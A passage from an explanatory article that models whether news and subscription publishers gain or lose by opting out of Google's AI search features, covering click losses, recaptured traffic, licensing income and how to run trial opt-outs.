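Both sites lose clicks by leaving, but the subscription site makes money because it gains ten extra subscriptions. With four, it would break even, and with none it would lose £400 a month.

The ad-funded site's result depends heavily on s. If 80% of its AI readers would have come anyway, it would lose 20,000 clicks by opting out and win back 20,000. A publisher therefore can't tell from 100,000 clicks in the AI report alone whether it should stay in or could leave with no net loss of clicks.

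### Adding the value of a licence

Licensing income has its own term, L, because it doesn't depend on clicks. L is the change in licensing income that opting out would cause, so it excludes any fee the site would receive either way.

L can be negative, for instance if a publisher loses its pilot AI deal with Google by opting out. If the subscription site lost such a deal worth £1,000 a month, its £600 gain would become a £400 loss. L can also be positive. Another AI company might pay the ad-funded site an extra £1,000 a month because Google's AI features no longer made its articles available for free. The site would then gain £200 by opting out, despite 40,000 fewer visits.

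A publisher that includes a hoped-for deal in this calculation should value it at much less than a signed offer. Click data may make a deal more likely, because a publisher that finds A is tiny can threaten to opt out without risking much. Google has always been able to see A for every site, and each publisher can now see its own.

The calculation also shows how Buttle's theory would work in practice. Google can raise A by making links in AI answers more prominent, until a site would lose more traffic by opting out than it could win back. This would help the site's traffic in the short term but weaken its case for payment.

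### What the reports supply and what needs a trial

The new reports supply A, which a publisher can break down by page and by country. Wilson-Beales suggests adding it up by section and showing the totals to whoever makes the decision. The totals are likely to vary a lot between sections. In figures published by Search Engine Land, AI Overviews appeared on about 95% of comparison searches and 86% of questions, but on only about 5% of searches by people ready to buy, so a product comparison site like Trusted Reviews has far more at stake than a shop does with its checkout pages.

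A is also a rough ceiling on the clicks a site would lose directly. If AI features supply 1% of a publisher's search clicks, a publisher that opts out for a month should lose at most about 1% of that month's clicks. It can experiment with little risk, though a gain or loss that small may be hard to detect. If AI features supply 20%, a trial would produce a clear result, but the publisher could lose many clicks. The ceiling may not hold for news sites, because Google's help pages don't specify whether the AI report counts clicks on Top Stories inside AI Overviews. If it doesn't, a news site could lose more than A.

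Publishers can't get s or R from the reports, because both describe what readers would do if the site were not in the AI answer, and Google can count only what readers did while it was there. To estimate them, a publisher has to remove all or part of the site from AI answers and see how the total changes.

Even a trial opt-out doesn't separate readers who switch to the ordinary listing from those who would have stopped at the summary. Suppose the ad-funded site opts out for a month and its search clicks fall by 40,000, with nothing else changing. It had 100,000 clicks from AI features, so 60,000 must have come back. Suppose 40,000 of these are from readers who switched and 20,000 are from readers who would have stopped at the summary. The publisher would see only the total of 60,000, but that is enough to decide whether to opt out. Before December, a publisher could have measured the fall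 without knowing how many AI clicks it had started with, as Shepard did.

Wilson-Beales could compare two periods on the first day, so the reports evidently include clicks from before the release. A publisher therefore doesn't have to wait another month for a baseline.

Click reports don't show what readers do after they reach the site, so publishers have to rely on their own analytics to find the value of a click. A publisher knows what an average visit earns, but readers from AI answers may subscribe more or less often than others.

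Extra subscriptions are the hardest part to measure. If the subscription site normally sells 500 a month, two ordinary months will typically differ by about 32 by chance, which would easily hide a gain of ten. Some readers also take months to decide whether to subscribe or cancel. The site could use a four-week trial to estimate fairly accurately how many clicks it would lose by leaving, but not to tell whether it would sell enough subscriptions to make up for them.
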